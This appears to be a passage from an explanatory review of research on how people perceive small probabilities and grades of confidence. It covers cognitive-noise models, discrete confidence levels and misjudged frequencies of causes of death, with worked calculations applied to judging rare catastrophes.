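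The model is only a partial guide to feelings about a catastrophe. The experiment tested no probability below 1 percent, so applying the model to 0.1 percent is an extrapolation. Participants also didn't have to judge a one-off future event. Tong and colleagues call the model a leading account of its kind, but Bedi argues that it can't explain why distortion occurs together with answers that vary less near 0 and 1. He makes the same criticism of the models of Khaw and colleagues and of Enke and Graeber, which explain the distortion by a pull towards a default.

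### Uncertain people move towards a default

If an unreliable garden thermometer shows 45°C in London in March, its owner should estimate a temperature closer to what is normal for the month. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020) apply this reasoning to choices in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They suggest that people who seem too cautious about small gambles are judging from noisy mental representations of the options, and that the same noise explains why their choices vary at random.

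Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, extend the idea to probabilities. A person sees a stated probability p but has only a noisy reading of it, r. To earn the most on average, she should bid

bid = (average value of p, given r) × payoff.

That average lies between what the reading suggests and what she has come to expect, so she typically bids too much when p is small and too little when it is large. People can bid this way without any special liking for long shots.

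In log odds the arithmetic is simple. If both her expectations and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate keeps a fraction s of the reading and takes the rest from her expectation, where

s = variance of expectations ÷ (variance of expectations + variance of noise).

This is the same straight line as Zhang and Maloney's, with her usual expectation as the crossover point. Here the noise causes the shrinking, and since the noise comes first, the shrinking doesn't reduce her accuracy any further. But the amount of noise can't be inferred from s alone. s is 0.5 whether the standard deviations of expectations and noise are both one unit or both two, yet she ranks neighbouring risks correctly 95 percent of the time in the first case and only about 80 percent in the second.

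Khaw and colleagues tested their model on 28 people who bid for lotteries. The probability, the size of the payoff and whether it was a gain or a loss all varied independently. Each lottery came up several times, so the researchers could measure how much a person's bids for it varied. The model that fit best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, had noise in how people read the probability, how they read the payoff, and how they judged what a given bid was worth. Some of the compression in what people pay therefore doesn't come from how they read the probability.

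In the same experiment, bids rose less than in proportion to the stakes, especially at the smallest probabilities. Someone who infers her probability of harm from what she would give up to avoid it could therefore get a lower figure just because more was at stake. The experiment used ordinary sums of money, so its results may not extend to a catastrophe.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured people's doubts about their own answers in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, participants said how much a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were, in percent, that their true valuation lay within a $1 window around their answer. In another, they saw evidence about a hidden state, such as which of two urns a ball came from, and gave a probability. They then said how certain they were that the correct answer lay in a window of 2 percentage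 points around their own.

People expressed some doubt in more than 80 percent of the lottery decisions and more than 90 percent of the probability judgments. Their doubts were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.7 between repeated decisions of the same kind. Doubt was associated with compression, as each quarter of participants, from the most certain to the least, responded less to differences in probability than the one before. When people reported no doubt about a lottery, the median decision showed essentially no probability weighting.

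This correlation could arise because some people are worse at such tasks. To test whether difficulty itself matters, Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or by splitting one lottery into several stages. Participants became less certain and their answers became more compressed. The researchers leave open whether the noise compresses answers directly or whether people give more moderate answers because they know they may be wrong. Khaw and colleagues note that the payoff was the same size in every lottery, so people may have had trouble keeping the lottery's overall value in mind, rather than its probability.

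When people were less sure of their probability judgments, their answers were closer to 50 percent. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a column for general readers, Enke and Graeber recall that intelligence officers told Barack Obama in 2011 that the chance of finding Osama bin Laden in a compound in Pakistan was between 30 and 95 percent. Obama called it a coin flip. Enke and Graeber interpret "50:50" as a way of saying "I don't know". The default that people move towards when unsure can differ from 50 percent, and Enke and Graeber shifted it in experiments for an earlier version of the research.

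If people are more unsure about some risks than others, the pull toward a default can reverse the order of the risks as well as shrink the gaps between them. Suppose a woman's default is 50 percent, which is zero in log odds. She knows one risk well and keeps 70 percent of its log odds, so a true 1 percent becomes 3.9 percent. She hardly understands another and keeps only 30 percent, so a true 0.1 percent becomes 11 percent. She now thinks the smaller risk is nearly three times as likely as the larger one. A high estimate for an unfamiliar danger may partly reflect how unfamiliar it is, and two people who both say 10 percent may mean quite different things.

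### The same curve without any risk

Cognitive noise should distort any task in which people have to combine awkward numbers, whether or not the task involves chance. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by pairing lotteries with what he called mirrors. A lottery might offer a 10 percent chance of $25. Its mirror pays 10 percent of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but is described in the same roundabout way. If someone values the mirror at $4, their attitude to risk can't explain the error, because the mirror involves no risk.

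The blog Data Colada reports that people in the five experiments gave lotteries and mirrors almost the same values on average. In both, they overvalued small fractions and undervalued large ones, and the people who did this most with mirrors tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting is a response to complexity. Khaw and colleagues note that their theory predicts this similarity, because a noisy reading of "10 percent" has the same effect whether the 10 percent is a chance or a share.

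Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the result to a confusing design. They found that 75 percent of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions, and that these participants' answers produced the result. These participants also valued a plainly worse option above a better one 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. If many of them mistook a mirror for a lottery, they would value the two similarly.

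In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) agrees that the pattern in the mirrors seems to disappear at the median among people who made no errors. He replies that it persists at the mean for the same people, and that the median summarises these data badly. If most careful people value the mirrors correctly and a minority misvalue them in the predicted direction, the median will be correct and the mean will not. Complexity would then affect some people who understood the task, but this would not show that it explains most of the weighting curve. Even a perfect match between the two curves would not prove that they had the same cause.

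The dispute matters for felt confidence because a taste for or against risk affects what people choose, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect the probabilities they state. If Oprea's critics are right, we may learn little about stated beliefs from compression in gambles. Difficulty in handling an awkward quantity, however, could affect both choices and stated probabilities. Enke and Graeber's results give some support to a shared difficulty, since doubt accompanied compression both when people priced lotteries and when they stated probabilities.

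### Practice, attention and the low range

On the bounded model, people should be better at telling probabilities apart when they concentrate on a narrow range. Laurence Maloney, who helped develop the model, compares the brain to a microscope with variable magnification, able to take in a wide range of probabilities coarsely or a narrow range finely (Medical Xpress, 2020). He suggests that someone thinking about causes of death could focus on the range of very small probabilities.

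Suppose the noise is always a fifth of the width of a person's interval in log odds. If her interval runs from 0.05 to 99.95 percent, it is 15.2 units wide and the noise is 3.0 units, so she can tell 10 percent from 1 percent, or 1 percent from 0.1 percent, about 71 percent of the time. If she narrows the interval to between 0.05 and 20 percent, the noise falls to 1.2 units and her accuracy rises to about 91 percent.

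Causes of death are not an ideal case for studying small differences, though, because probabilities can all be small and still be far apart in log odds. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that the relative frequencies of causes of death span six orders of magnitude. That is nearly 14 units of log odds, while the whole range from 1 to 99 percent covers about 9.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for the effect in 12 earlier studies of gambles. Studies whose probabilities were spread more widely in log odds tended to have flatter weighting curves, with a correlation of −0.56 between spread and slope. But the studies also differed in other ways, and the correlation does not show that people can narrow the range at will. Frydman and Jin offer a related explanation of the weighting curve, called efficient coding, in which people have limited precision and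 judge most precisely the probabilities they have recently seen most often. A person who has spent the day on chances between 30 and 70 percent would then be poorly prepared to judge a risk of 0.1 percent.

There may be limits to how far anyone's scale can improve. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people with a larger capacity on one task tended to have a larger capacity on the other, with a correlation of 0.40. Among those who came back on a second day, the correlations between sessions were about 0.6. This is suggestive at most, because the researchers could measure the noise only indirectly. Their model also doesn't include learning, so it can't be used to predict how much practice would change the range a person uses.

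The accounts based on doubt suggest changing the problem rather than the range, since clearer evidence and simpler questions should reduce the pull towards the default. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider (2024) in which people who watched several draws from a lottery gave less distorted valuations. Nobody can watch draws from an unprecedented catastrophe, but a person could break it into steps that she understands better, provided that the extra steps don't make the problem harder. Extra steps did make it harder for Enke and Graeber's participants.

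Paying more attention to small probabilities may not help people tell them apart. In a theoretical model by Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), the best way to perceive a lottery is to sample its unlikely outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant. The extra samples could help a person perceive a rare outcome more precisely, but if she did not correct for the oversampling, they could also make the outcome seem too likely. She might then attend closely to a 0.1 percent risk and a 1 percent risk and overestimate both. Bedi's experiments suggest that reference points also affect judgments. When he added a boundary at 50 percent, the weighting curve split in two and people's valuations of lotteries shifted by about 15 percent. A marker at 1 percent might make judgments on either side of it more precise, or it might only pull answers towards 1 percent.

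Researchers could test whether noise or a floor is the problem by asking people to rank many pairs of events, several times each, whose true probabilities are near 1 and 0.1 percent. If the problem is noise, pooling a person's answers should raise her accuracy. If her scale has a hard floor above 1 percent, her accuracy should stay near 50 percent however many answers they pool. Pooling would also fail if she made the same mistake each time, so they would need to check whether she repeated the same wrong rankings.

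## How many grades of confidence can people use?

A person who sorts every small risk into "unlikely" or "very unlikely" can't distinguish all three of the risks 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. Three grades are enough if one boundary lies between 10 and 1 percent and another between 1 and 0.1 percent. But someone with twenty grades would still confuse all three risks if her lowest grade ran from 0 to 12 percent, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as the number of grades. Researchers have looked for grades in how people act on their confidence and in how they choose between gambles.

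### Measuring confidence without a rating scale

A rating scale is a poor way to count grades of confidence, since people may use ten numbers only because the scale offers ten. In *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions*, Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues (2020) instead inferred confidence from a later choice. In their dual-decision task, a person makes two decisions in a row, and the correct answer to the second depends on whether she got the first right.

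Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025) describe a version with dots in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*. The participant sees two groups of dots and tries to pick the larger, then sees a new pair. If her first choice was correct, the larger group in the new pair is on the right, and if it was wrong, the larger group is on the left. She knows this rule but has to judge for herself whether her first choice was correct.

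If she is certain that it was, she can answer "right" without looking at the new pair. If she was guessing, she has to rely on what she sees. In between, she should lean towards "right", and lean further the surer she is. Suppose that her impression of the new pair is a number, positive when the right-hand group looks larger, with noise σ. To be correct as often as possible, she should answer "right" whenever that number is above

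cut-off = σ × Φ⁻¹(1−c),

where c is the probability that her first choice was correct and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The cut-off is 0 when c is 50 percent, −0.67σ at 75 percent and −1.28σ at 90 percent. A researcher who sees how far she leans can therefore work out how confident she was.

An ideal reasoner's cut-off would shift smoothly with c. In the rival model, people have a few fixed cut-offs. Someone with two levels of confidence, for example, would use one cut-off when the first pair looked clear and another when it looked doubtful.

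*Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete* (Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo, 2016), an early test on nine people, found that a model with two or three confidence levels predicted their choices better than the ideal model did. A 2017 preprint by Lisi, Mongillo and Gorea put the number of levels at two, and at most four, and rejected a model in which people base their decisions on a sample from the full range of possibilities. The abstract of the 2020 paper refers to "a few discrete confidence levels" and gives no maximum. People used their confidence to improve their second decisions, but they fell short of the ideal.

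Lisi gives a lower figure in *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, an account of the research for general readers. He writes that one bit of information, high or low, was enough to explain how participants used their confidence. He also says the team found a flaw while preparing the data and code for release, and had to collect more data before publishing.

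Two levels may be enough to explain these choices even if people have more, because the task rarely separates levels of confidence close to certainty. The ideal cut-off is −2.33σ for someone who is 99 percent sure and −3.09σ for someone who is 99.9 percent sure, so their answers differ only when the impression of the new pair falls between those values. If the new pair is too evenly matched to tell apart, their answers differ in 0.9 percent of trials, or about twice in 250, compared with 40 percent of trials for people who are 50 and 90 percent sure. The experiment could therefore easily miss a boundary between 99 and 99.9 percent, which people would need to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

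The task also concerned perception, where people judge something in front of them and are right or wrong within seconds. Lisi and colleagues found only a few levels of confidence, which makes it less likely that people have a finely graded sense of confidence in general. But this is only indirect evidence about opinions on future events.

### A smooth feeling can also be coarse

Xue (2024) notes that several papers with more complex tasks have rejected the hypothesis that confidence is the Bayesian probability of being right. These results do not prove that confidence comes in steps, because it could depart from that probability and still vary smoothly.

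Lisi, Pabst and Wood tested two ways this might happen. A person may consistently misjudge how noisy her own impressions are, which they call confidence bias, or her estimate of that noise may change from trial to trial, which they call confidence noise. If she thinks her impressions are 1.5 times as noisy as they are, evidence that should make her 90, 99 and 99.9 percent sure will make her 80, 94 and 98 percent sure. Her confidence is too low and the differences in odds have shrunk, but the three levels are still distinct.

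They reanalysed two published sets of data, including the one from 2020, and ran two new studies. In one, 21 people judged which of two countries had the higher gross domestic product (GDP) per person. In the other, 23 people did the GDP task and the dot task, and 14 of them also compared the calories in foods. Overall, the bias model fitted best. People were underconfident about dots, while in the knowledge tasks their confidence was less biased but noisier. The comparison did not include a model with only a few levels of confidence, so it can't show whether smooth confidence explains the choices better than such a model would.

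The extra noise in the knowledge tasks is more relevant to catastrophes than the number of confidence levels people can use for dots. Estimating the probability of a disaster is more like comparing two economies from memory than comparing two groups of dots. If confidence about such questions is noisier, people can reliably use fewer grades of it.

Noise in felt confidence limits how many grades a person can use reliably. If a grade counts as reliable when a feeling that belongs in its middle stays inside it 95 percent of the time, each grade has to be about 3.9 times as wide as the standard deviation of the noise. The range from 0.1 to 99.9 percent covers 13.8 units of log odds, so with a standard deviation of one unit, a person has only about three and a half reliable grades. That is close to the numbers from the dual-decision task, even though this calculation treats confidence as continuous.

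Memory researchers have a similar dispute. *Discrete-state versus continuous models of the confidence-accuracy relationship in recognition memory* (Delay and Wixted, 2021) explains that signal detection theory assumes people recognise things by a continuous signal. Rival theories assume that memory has a few discrete states. Which theory is right matters in court, where a jury may have to decide how much weight to give an eyewitness's confidence.

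The confidence that guides a choice may also differ from the confidence a person reports. In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* (Constant, Pereira and colleagues, 2023), 21 participants did a version of the dual-decision task with moving dots and rated their confidence in the second decision at the end of each trial. What they already knew affected their decisions and their reported confidence differently. The number of confidence levels that guide a choice may therefore differ from the number a person can feel when asked for a probability.

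### Sixteen steps on a roulette wheel

Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain*, tested whether people perceive probabilities in discrete steps. On each trial, people chose between a single roulette wheel and a group of two or three wheels on a screen, all partly gold. The single wheel won if it stopped on gold, and the group won only if every wheel in it did. The computer adjusted the gold area of the single wheel until the person picked it about as often as the group. For example, if a group had two wheels that were 26 and 15 percent gold, the chance of both stopping on gold was 3.9 percent, so someone who judged correctly would be indifferent when the single wheel was 3.9 percent gold.

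Their model passes the probability of each wheel in the group through a weighting curve, rounds each result to one of 2ⁿ equal steps, and multiplies the rounded values together. Here n is the number of bits, so four bits gives 16 steps, each covering 6.25 percentage points of weight.

Tee and Taylor recruited 87 people for three experiments. They excluded those who repeatedly treated a group of wheels as more likely to win than one of the wheels in it. Of the 76 they analysed, 59 fitted a 4-bit model best. To check that their method wasn't creating the steps, they simulated a participant with a practically smooth curve and fitted the model to 100 sets of simulated choices. Every fit gave between 5 and 9 bits.

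That check is reassuring, but the simulated participant had the kind of smooth curve that the model assumes. A real person's curve may bend in ways that the formula can't fit, and a staircase might fit those bends better even if the person doesn't perceive probabilities in steps. The model also rounds the wheels in the group but not the single wheel, and it is not obvious why someone would perceive one wheel in steps and another exactly.

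The figure of 16 is also less precise than it looks. Tee and Taylor allowed only whole numbers of bits, so the nearest alternatives were 8 and 32 steps. In the first experiment, people's best fits ranged from 2 to 5 bits. After seeing that 4 was the most common, they added models fixed at 4 bits. These models had fewer adjustable values and so were harder to reject, which changed some people's best fit to 4 bits. The wheel pairs in the second experiment used only ten different probabilities, so that experiment could not have shown all 16 steps directly.

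### Do risks of 1, 5 and 10 percent feel the same?

Tee and Taylor apply their finding to the risk that engine failure will crash an aircraft. They argue that people would treat risks of 1, 5 and 10 percent alike, and would probably refuse to fly until the risk fell to perhaps 0.001 percent or lower.

Their own illustrative curve doesn't support this. It is

w(p) = exp(−0.9(−ln p)^0.6).

For a 10 percent risk, −ln p is 2.303. Raising that to the power 0.6 gives 1.649, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.484. The weight is exp(−1.484), or 0.227. The same calculation gives 0.176 for 5 percent, 0.105 for 1 percent and 0.057 for 0.1 percent. The next table shows which step each weight falls on, counting from the bottom.

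| Number of equal steps | 10% risk | 5% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| 8 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| 4 | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |

With 16 steps of confidence, risks of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 percent all feel different. With eight, 10 percent feels the same as 5 percent, and 1 percent feels the same as 0.1 percent. With four, all of these risks feel the same.

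The steps are equal in weight but cover very unequal ranges of probability, because the curve is so steep near zero. With 16 steps, the lowest covers 0 to 0.15 percent, and the next three end at 1.8, 6.0 and 12.8 percent. A person with this scale would notice the difference between 0.14 and 0.16 percent but not between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. She also wouldn't notice a risk falling from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, since both are on the lowest step.

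Which risks share a step depends on the weighting curve. The 1992 curve for losses gives risks of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent weights of 17.0, 4.0 and 0.84 percent. On a 16-step scale, that puts the 10 percent risk on the third step and the other two on the lowest. Tee and Taylor found that the position of the steps varied from person to person, so two people with 16 steps each could disagree about whether 1 percent feels different from 0.1 percent.

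All these results extrapolate from the experiments. The second experiment provided the least evidence about the steps that matter most for small risks, because the smallest gold share in its pairs of wheels was 15 percent, higher than any risk in the aircraft example.

Refusing to fly at both a 1 percent and a 10 percent risk of a crash is also poor evidence that the two risks feel the same. A crash is so bad that most people would refuse either risk. Someone who had to board one of two aircraft, one at each risk, might still care very much which she took, and her choice would show whether she felt the difference.

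### Could people feel a tenth of a factor of ten?

Turing and Good claimed that people can just perceive a change of one deciban. If so, people can feel much finer differences in confidence, with about ten noticeable steps between 1 and 10 percent and 60 between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The next step up from 1 percent would be 1.26 percent.

Someone who starts at even odds and draws a white ball from one of D'Agostini's boxes goes to 93 percent confidence. If she puts the ball back and draws white again, she goes to 99.4 percent. Each white ball adds about 11 decibans, so on Turing and Good's view both should feel like large changes. If she has only two levels of confidence, high and low, the first ball may move her to "high", and the second would then leave her confidence unchanged.

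Neither the deciban claim nor D'Agostini's similar estimate is based on a reported experiment, but two old gambling puzzles offer a rough check. Gyenis and Kornai (2019) use them in *Naive probability* to argue that even experienced gamblers have a poor feel for probabilities. In the 1650s, the Chevalier de Méré asked whether at least one six in four rolls of a die (51.8 percent) was more likely than at least one double six in 24 rolls of two dice (49.1 percent). Samuel Pepys later asked Isaac Newton about another pair of bets, with probabilities of 61.9 and 59.7 percent.

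The two gaps are 0.46 and 0.39 decibans. Both are slightly below the half-deciban that Good gave as the lower limit of perception, so the gamblers' difficulty is compatible with his claim, but it doesn't confirm it, since people might also miss a gap five times as large. Gyenis and Kornai take the puzzles as a sign that people are insensitive below 1 percent, but neither puzzle involves a probability that small, and both gaps are larger than 2 percentage points.

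The general practitioners who assessed the same heart-failure cases twice gave answers with noise of about 8 percentage points, which is 1.4 decibans near 50 percent. A specialist judging familiar cases in the middle of the range might therefore be sensitive to differences of around one deciban. There is no similar evidence for unfamiliar events with probabilities around 1 percent.

The deciban claim is also about changes in evidence, while someone who consults a gut feeling about a catastrophe has to identify a level of confidence. Tee and Taylor cite the psychologist George Miller, who reported in 1956 that people judging where a pointer was on a line could distinguish nine or ten positions (about 3.25 bits).

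Even if a person's felt confidence had very little noise, she would have far fewer reliable grades of confidence than noticeable changes in it. With noise of just one deciban, she would have about 15 reliable grades between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, by the same 95 percent standard as before, and fewer than three between 1 and 10 percent. She could still distinguish 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, but only if her noise stayed this low for rare events.

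### Seven grades on a logarithmic scale

Gyenis and Kornai propose that in everyday thinking people sort events into seven grades: impossible, conceivable, unlikely, neither likely nor unlikely, likely, typical and necessary. They give traffic accidents as an example of "unlikely" and being struck by a meteorite as an example of "conceivable". They did not measure these grades in an experiment, and they call the number seven more an illustration than a commitment.

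They take the phrase "one in a billion," or −20.7 in log odds, as the line between "impossible" and "conceivable." Dividing −20.7 by the square root of ten, about 3.16, gives −6.6, or 0.14 percent, as the boundary between "conceivable" and "unlikely." Dividing again gives −2.1, or 11.2 percent, as the upper limit of "unlikely." Starting from one in a million instead moves those two boundaries to 1.25 and 20.1 percent.

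| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | unlikely | unlikely | conceivable |
| One in a million | unlikely | conceivable | conceivable |

A 1 percent risk gets the same grade as a 10 percent risk in one version and as a 0.1 percent risk in the other. Gyenis and Kornai are concerned with the overall scheme and do not defend particular cut-offs, but the cut-offs determine which of these three risks share a grade. A single grade can span more than a factor of ten, so a logarithmic scale doesn't guarantee that people can tell apart risks that differ by that much.

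They also stress that the boundaries are fuzzy. Fuzziness can make a coarse scale more informative if a person judges the same risk repeatedly. Suppose she has only two grades, "unlikely" for risks above 1 percent and "conceivable" for risks below it, and that her feeling varies by one unit of log odds. She will call a 10 percent risk "unlikely" 99 percent of the time, a 1 percent risk half the time and a 0.1 percent risk 1 percent of the time. It would be hard to tell from one answer which risk she is judging, but the mix of answers over many occasions would identify it. With a sharp boundary and no variation in her feeling, she would give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would add no information.

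Coarse grades cause further errors when people combine them. In Gyenis and Kornai's model, an outcome with several possible causes gets the grade of its most likely cause. They give the example of death by lightning, shark attack and other remote causes. Each is graded "conceivable", and the model gives "death by some remote cause" the same grade, although together the causes may be common enough to raise it to "unlikely". If a disaster could come about in 50 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, its overall probability would be about 4.9 percent, but someone who graded it by its most likely cause would still be thinking of 0.1 percent.

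When events have to happen in sequence, the model errs in the other direction, because it gives the whole sequence the grade of its least likely step. If a disaster requires five independent steps, each with a probability of 50 percent, its probability is 3.1 percent. The model grades the disaster "neither likely nor unlikely", because each step has that grade, but 3.1 percent falls within "unlikely" on either set of boundaries. A person who breaks a disaster into steps and grades each one by feel, without multiplying the probabilities, can therefore overestimate its probability.

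## How well do people judge rare dangers whose rates are known?

Causes of death test this more directly than gambles or dots, because people have to judge each danger for themselves and researchers can compare their answers with official statistics. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) covered 41 causes of death in the United States. Each year, poisoning by vitamins killed about one person in 200 million, stroke about one in 1,000, and all diseases together about one in 120. Only four had a yearly risk above 0.1 percent, and none reached 1 percent.

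### Which of two causes kills more people?

In the main experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, saw 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they said which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The students picked the right cause 71 percent of the time and the League members 77 percent.

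The students were more accurate when the true ratio between the two causes was larger. The next table averages their results over groups of pairs with similar ratios. The judged ratios are geometric means, which keep a few very large answers from dominating. An answer in the wrong direction counts as a ratio less than 1.

| True ratio | Number of pairs | Students who picked the right cause | Average judged ratio |
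|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 22 | 50% | 1.2 |
| About 2 | 11 | 58% | 1.6 |
| About 10 | 10 | 73% | 5.6 |
| About 100 | 10 | 82% | 24 |
| About 1,000 | 7 | 86% | 35 |
| About 10,000 | 6 | 94% | 480 |
| About 100,000 | 4 | 96% | 500 |

When the two causes were nearly equally common, the students did about as well as chance. When one cause was ten times as common as the other, they were right 73 percent of the time, slightly worse than the 80 percent expected of someone whose feelings have a noise of two units of log odds. Their judged ratios also grew too slowly, increasing by a factor of only about 90 between the tenfold pairs and the 100,000-fold pairs, while the true ratio increased by a factor of 10,000.

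Random noise can't explain all the mistakes, because people often agreed on the wrong answer. Strokes killed nearly twice as many Americans as accidents did, but 80 percent of the students thought that accidents killed more. On average they judged accidents 26 times as deadly as stroke, stroke 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema, and accidents 269 times as deadly as emphysema. The last figure is almost exactly the product of the other two (276), so the students as a group had a consistent scale that put accidents in the wrong place. Individuals were also consistent. The experiment included 18 sets of three causes in which people compared each cause with the other two, and the median person ranked 17 of the sets without contradiction. A person can therefore consistently feel that one danger is greater than another when it is actually smaller.

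Lichtenstein and colleagues warned another 30 students that vivid or well-publicised causes of death tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this bias their answers. These students did no better than those who received no warning.

### How much of a hundredfold ratio survives?

One pair of causes of death shows how much people's accuracy depends on the task. Appendicitis killed 440 people per 100 million each year, and cancers of the digestive system killed 46,600, about 105 times as many. When students compared the two directly, 89 percent picked cancer as the more common cause, and their average estimate of the ratio was 30. For probabilities this small, the gap in log odds is almost exactly the natural logarithm of the ratio. The judged gap was therefore 3.41, about 73 percent of the true gap of 4.65.

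In a separate experiment, 74 students estimated the number of deaths from each cause, in two groups that started from different reference figures. Appendicitis killed about 900 Americans a year and digestive cancers about 95,000. One group's average estimates were 880 and 4,878, and the other's were 416 and 2,209. The estimates for appendicitis were fairly close, but those for digestive cancers were far too low. In both groups, the ratio between the two estimates was only a little over 5, when the true ratio was over 100, so the estimates preserved little more than a third of the gap in log odds.

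Students' estimates were very different for other pairs of causes whose death rates differed about a hundredfold. Lightning killed about 104 times as many people as poisoning by vitamins, but only half the students picked lightning as the more common cause of death, and their average estimate of the ratio was 1.45. All diseases together killed 100 times as many people as accidental falls, but the average estimate was 324. Students underestimated the first ratio and overestimated the second, so a correction that improved one estimate would make the other worse.

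### The effect of a reference figure

Each student who estimated numbers of deaths received one figure to start from. Forty learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 learned that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct, so anyone who knew how the causes of death compared would have reached the same estimates from either one.

The reference figure had the most influence on estimates for the smallest risks. The group with the larger figure gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its estimates were about twice as high overall, excluding the two reference causes, and about four times as high for the seven rarest causes that killed anyone. Botulism, for instance, killed about two people a year, and the average estimates were 379 in the group with the larger figure and 88 in the other. For all cancers together, the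 averages were close, at 47,523 and 43,772.

Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The dividing line was about 800 deaths a year for the group given the larger reference figure and about 250 for the other group. Heart disease killed 738,000 people a year, but neither group's average estimate reached 26,000.

Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether this result could be explained by people avoiding very large or very small numbers. They asked other students how much more often one English word appears in print than another. A tenfold increase in the true ratio raised the average judged ratio slightly more than tenfold. Students could therefore use large numbers when they had plenty of experience to go on, and they have far more experience of words than of deaths.

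### Ranking is easier than sizing

In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) gave the same 106 pairs to 45 students in Germany, who were right 71.2 percent of the time. They also asked students to estimate how many people each cause killed in Germany, and how many new cases of various cancers and infections there were each year.

They analysed the estimates using Brown and Siegler's distinction between "mapping knowledge", which is knowing how things rank, and "metric knowledge", which is knowing roughly how big they are. A rank correlation measures mapping knowledge, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. For metric knowledge, the table below gives the average error on a logarithmic scale, converted into a factor.

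| Estimates | Rank correlation of median estimates with true figures | Typical error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of death | 0.93 | Factor of 3.0 |
| Cancers | 0.55 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Infections | 0.63 | Factor of 5.9 |

Students ranked infections by number of cases slightly more accurately than cancers, but their estimates of the numbers were much less accurate. A third of the infections had ten or fewer cases a year, and since nobody can guess fewer than zero, large errors about rare diseases are nearly all overestimates. Diphtheria had one case a year, and the median estimate was 1,000. For causes of death, the ranking was almost perfect, but estimates were typically three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could make a 1 percent risk seem like 3 percent or 0.3 percent.

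The rank correlations use a group's median answers, and taking the median cancels out much of the individual error. For a typical individual, the correlation was 0.81 for causes of death but only about 0.4 for cancers and infections.

### Can unbiased noise explain the compression?

The children of very tall parents are usually tall, but closer to the average than their parents. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and it occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. Hertwig and colleagues argue that much of the apparent bias about rare dangers is of this kind. Suppose that true and judged frequencies have the same average and the same spread, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that the correlation between them is ρ. Then

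expected judgment = ρ × true value,

with both values measured as distances from the average. If ρ is 0.8, people will on average judge a cause that is 100 times rarer than average to be only about 40 times rarer, because 100 to the power 0.8 is 40. They will seem to overestimate it even if they have no particular tendency to exaggerate rare dangers.

The same rule works in the other direction. A cause that people judge to be 100 times rarer than average is typically only about 40 times rarer, so people underestimate the frequency of the causes they call rare. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in their own data when they grouped the causes by estimated frequency instead of true frequency. The usual curve alone therefore doesn't show that people are biased about rare dangers.

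However, the argument needs the assumption of equal spread. If people simply added random errors to the true values, with equal chances of going too high or too low on the logarithmic scale, their average answer for each cause would still be correct. Their answers would also be more spread out than the true values. In general, the share of a true gap that survives in the average answers is

ρ × (spread of the answers ÷ spread of the true values).

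The 1978 data allow a rough estimate of how much of the shrinkage came from imperfect correlation and how much from answers that were less spread out than the true rates. The median correlation for individual students was 0.66 in the group given the larger reference figure and 0.77 in the other. If the answers had been as spread out as the true rates, those correlations would have shrunk a hundredfold ratio to 21 and 35. The curves that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted imply that, in the middle of the range, it shrank to between 8 and 13. On a logarithmic scale, imperfect correlation therefore accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the shrinkage, and the narrower spread accounts for the rest.

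Hertwig and colleagues conclude that unsystematic variation explains "a substantial proportion" of the error, but not all of it, and give no figure. They suggest that people may also avoid very high numbers, or may sensibly move an uncertain estimate towards a typical value, as in the noise models of Khaw and colleagues.

Hertwig and colleagues also used the scatter in people's estimates to predict how many would pick the wrong cause in each pair. Predicted and actual errors correlated at 0.84, and in 82 of the 106 pairs they predicted more errors than people made. This is weaker support for random error than it seems, because the calculation started from the participants' own average estimates. If most people wrongly believed that accidents killed more people than strokes, the calculation would predict that error too, although it isn't random.

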